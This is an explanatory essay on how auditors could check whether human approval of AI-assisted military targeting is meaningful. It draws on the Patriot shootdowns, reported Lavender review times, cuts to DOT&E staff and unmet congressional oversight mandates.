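After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, a Defense Science Board task force found that the crews had no way to question the system. A log of the crews' actions could show that a person was present, but not that they had any way to detect the mistake. An audit therefore has to reconstruct what was on the screen and what else the operator could have consulted. Kane and Chaudhry note that Patriot was a narrow system that had been tested for decades, unlike the language models that the Pentagon now wants within 30 days of release.

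According to an investigation by +972 Magazine, the Israeli system Lavender flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly estimated that it was wrong in 10% of cases, and reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli military disputes parts of that account.

If the figures are right, about 3,700 people were wrongly on the list. By the law of detection, reviewers who need two minutes on average to find an error would catch 15% of the errors by spending 20 seconds on each name, and would miss about 3,100. Even if they needed only 20 seconds on average, they would miss about 1,400. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has published how long reviewers took to find an error in Lavender's output.

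US targeting doctrine requires positive identification of the target, an estimate of harm to civilians weighed against military necessity, and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. Auditors could ask for each step's start and end times. If all the steps together took 20 seconds, nobody can have done them properly. A quick final approval alone doesn't prove neglect, because staff can do much of the work in advance.

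### Who can do the auditing?

An auditor needs access to classified records and must not answer to the people whose decisions it examines. The Pentagon office closest to this description is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently assesses whether weapons and software work in realistic conditions. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Secretary Hegseth ordered it in May 2025 to cut its staff roughly in half within seven days. They write that it has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. The office that develops the department's AI testing processes also lost staff this year, just as it began to improve them.

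In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), acting head Carroll Quade writes that the office has "maintained its objectivity and independence" and has reset its priorities to support faster purchasing. The office plans to use data from early operational use and to work with industry on building diagnostics into software, which would bring its work closer to auditing. It also wants to measure operators' workload and fatigue. It says surveys are often the only way to do this, but approval times would be another. The report responds to the charge that the office has lost its independence, but even an independent office can have too few people to examine thousands of decisions.

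Congress tried to add capacity through the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which provided for a testing sandbox, a cross-functional evaluation team and a governance subcommittee to assign responsibility for overseeing AI. Kane and Chaudhry report that by August 2026 the department had set up none of them and had missed all three deadlines. They want Congress to pay for independent testing centres at universities and federally funded research institutes, which would compare each new model with human analysts on classified operational data. Both are committed critics of the current approach, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which focuses on AI safety.

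Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The department says its software agents offer options and do not select or strike targets themselves. Both can be true, because an officer can make the final decision without having time to examine it. Records of approval times and detection rates would show how often that happens.

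Suppliers also want the data. *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) argues that the military should continuously retest models on new data from operations and exercises, and send that data to developers without slowing operations. Callahan works for Scale AI, which sells AI services to the military. Before the military sends any records, the auditor should withhold a random sample from the supplier for independent checks.
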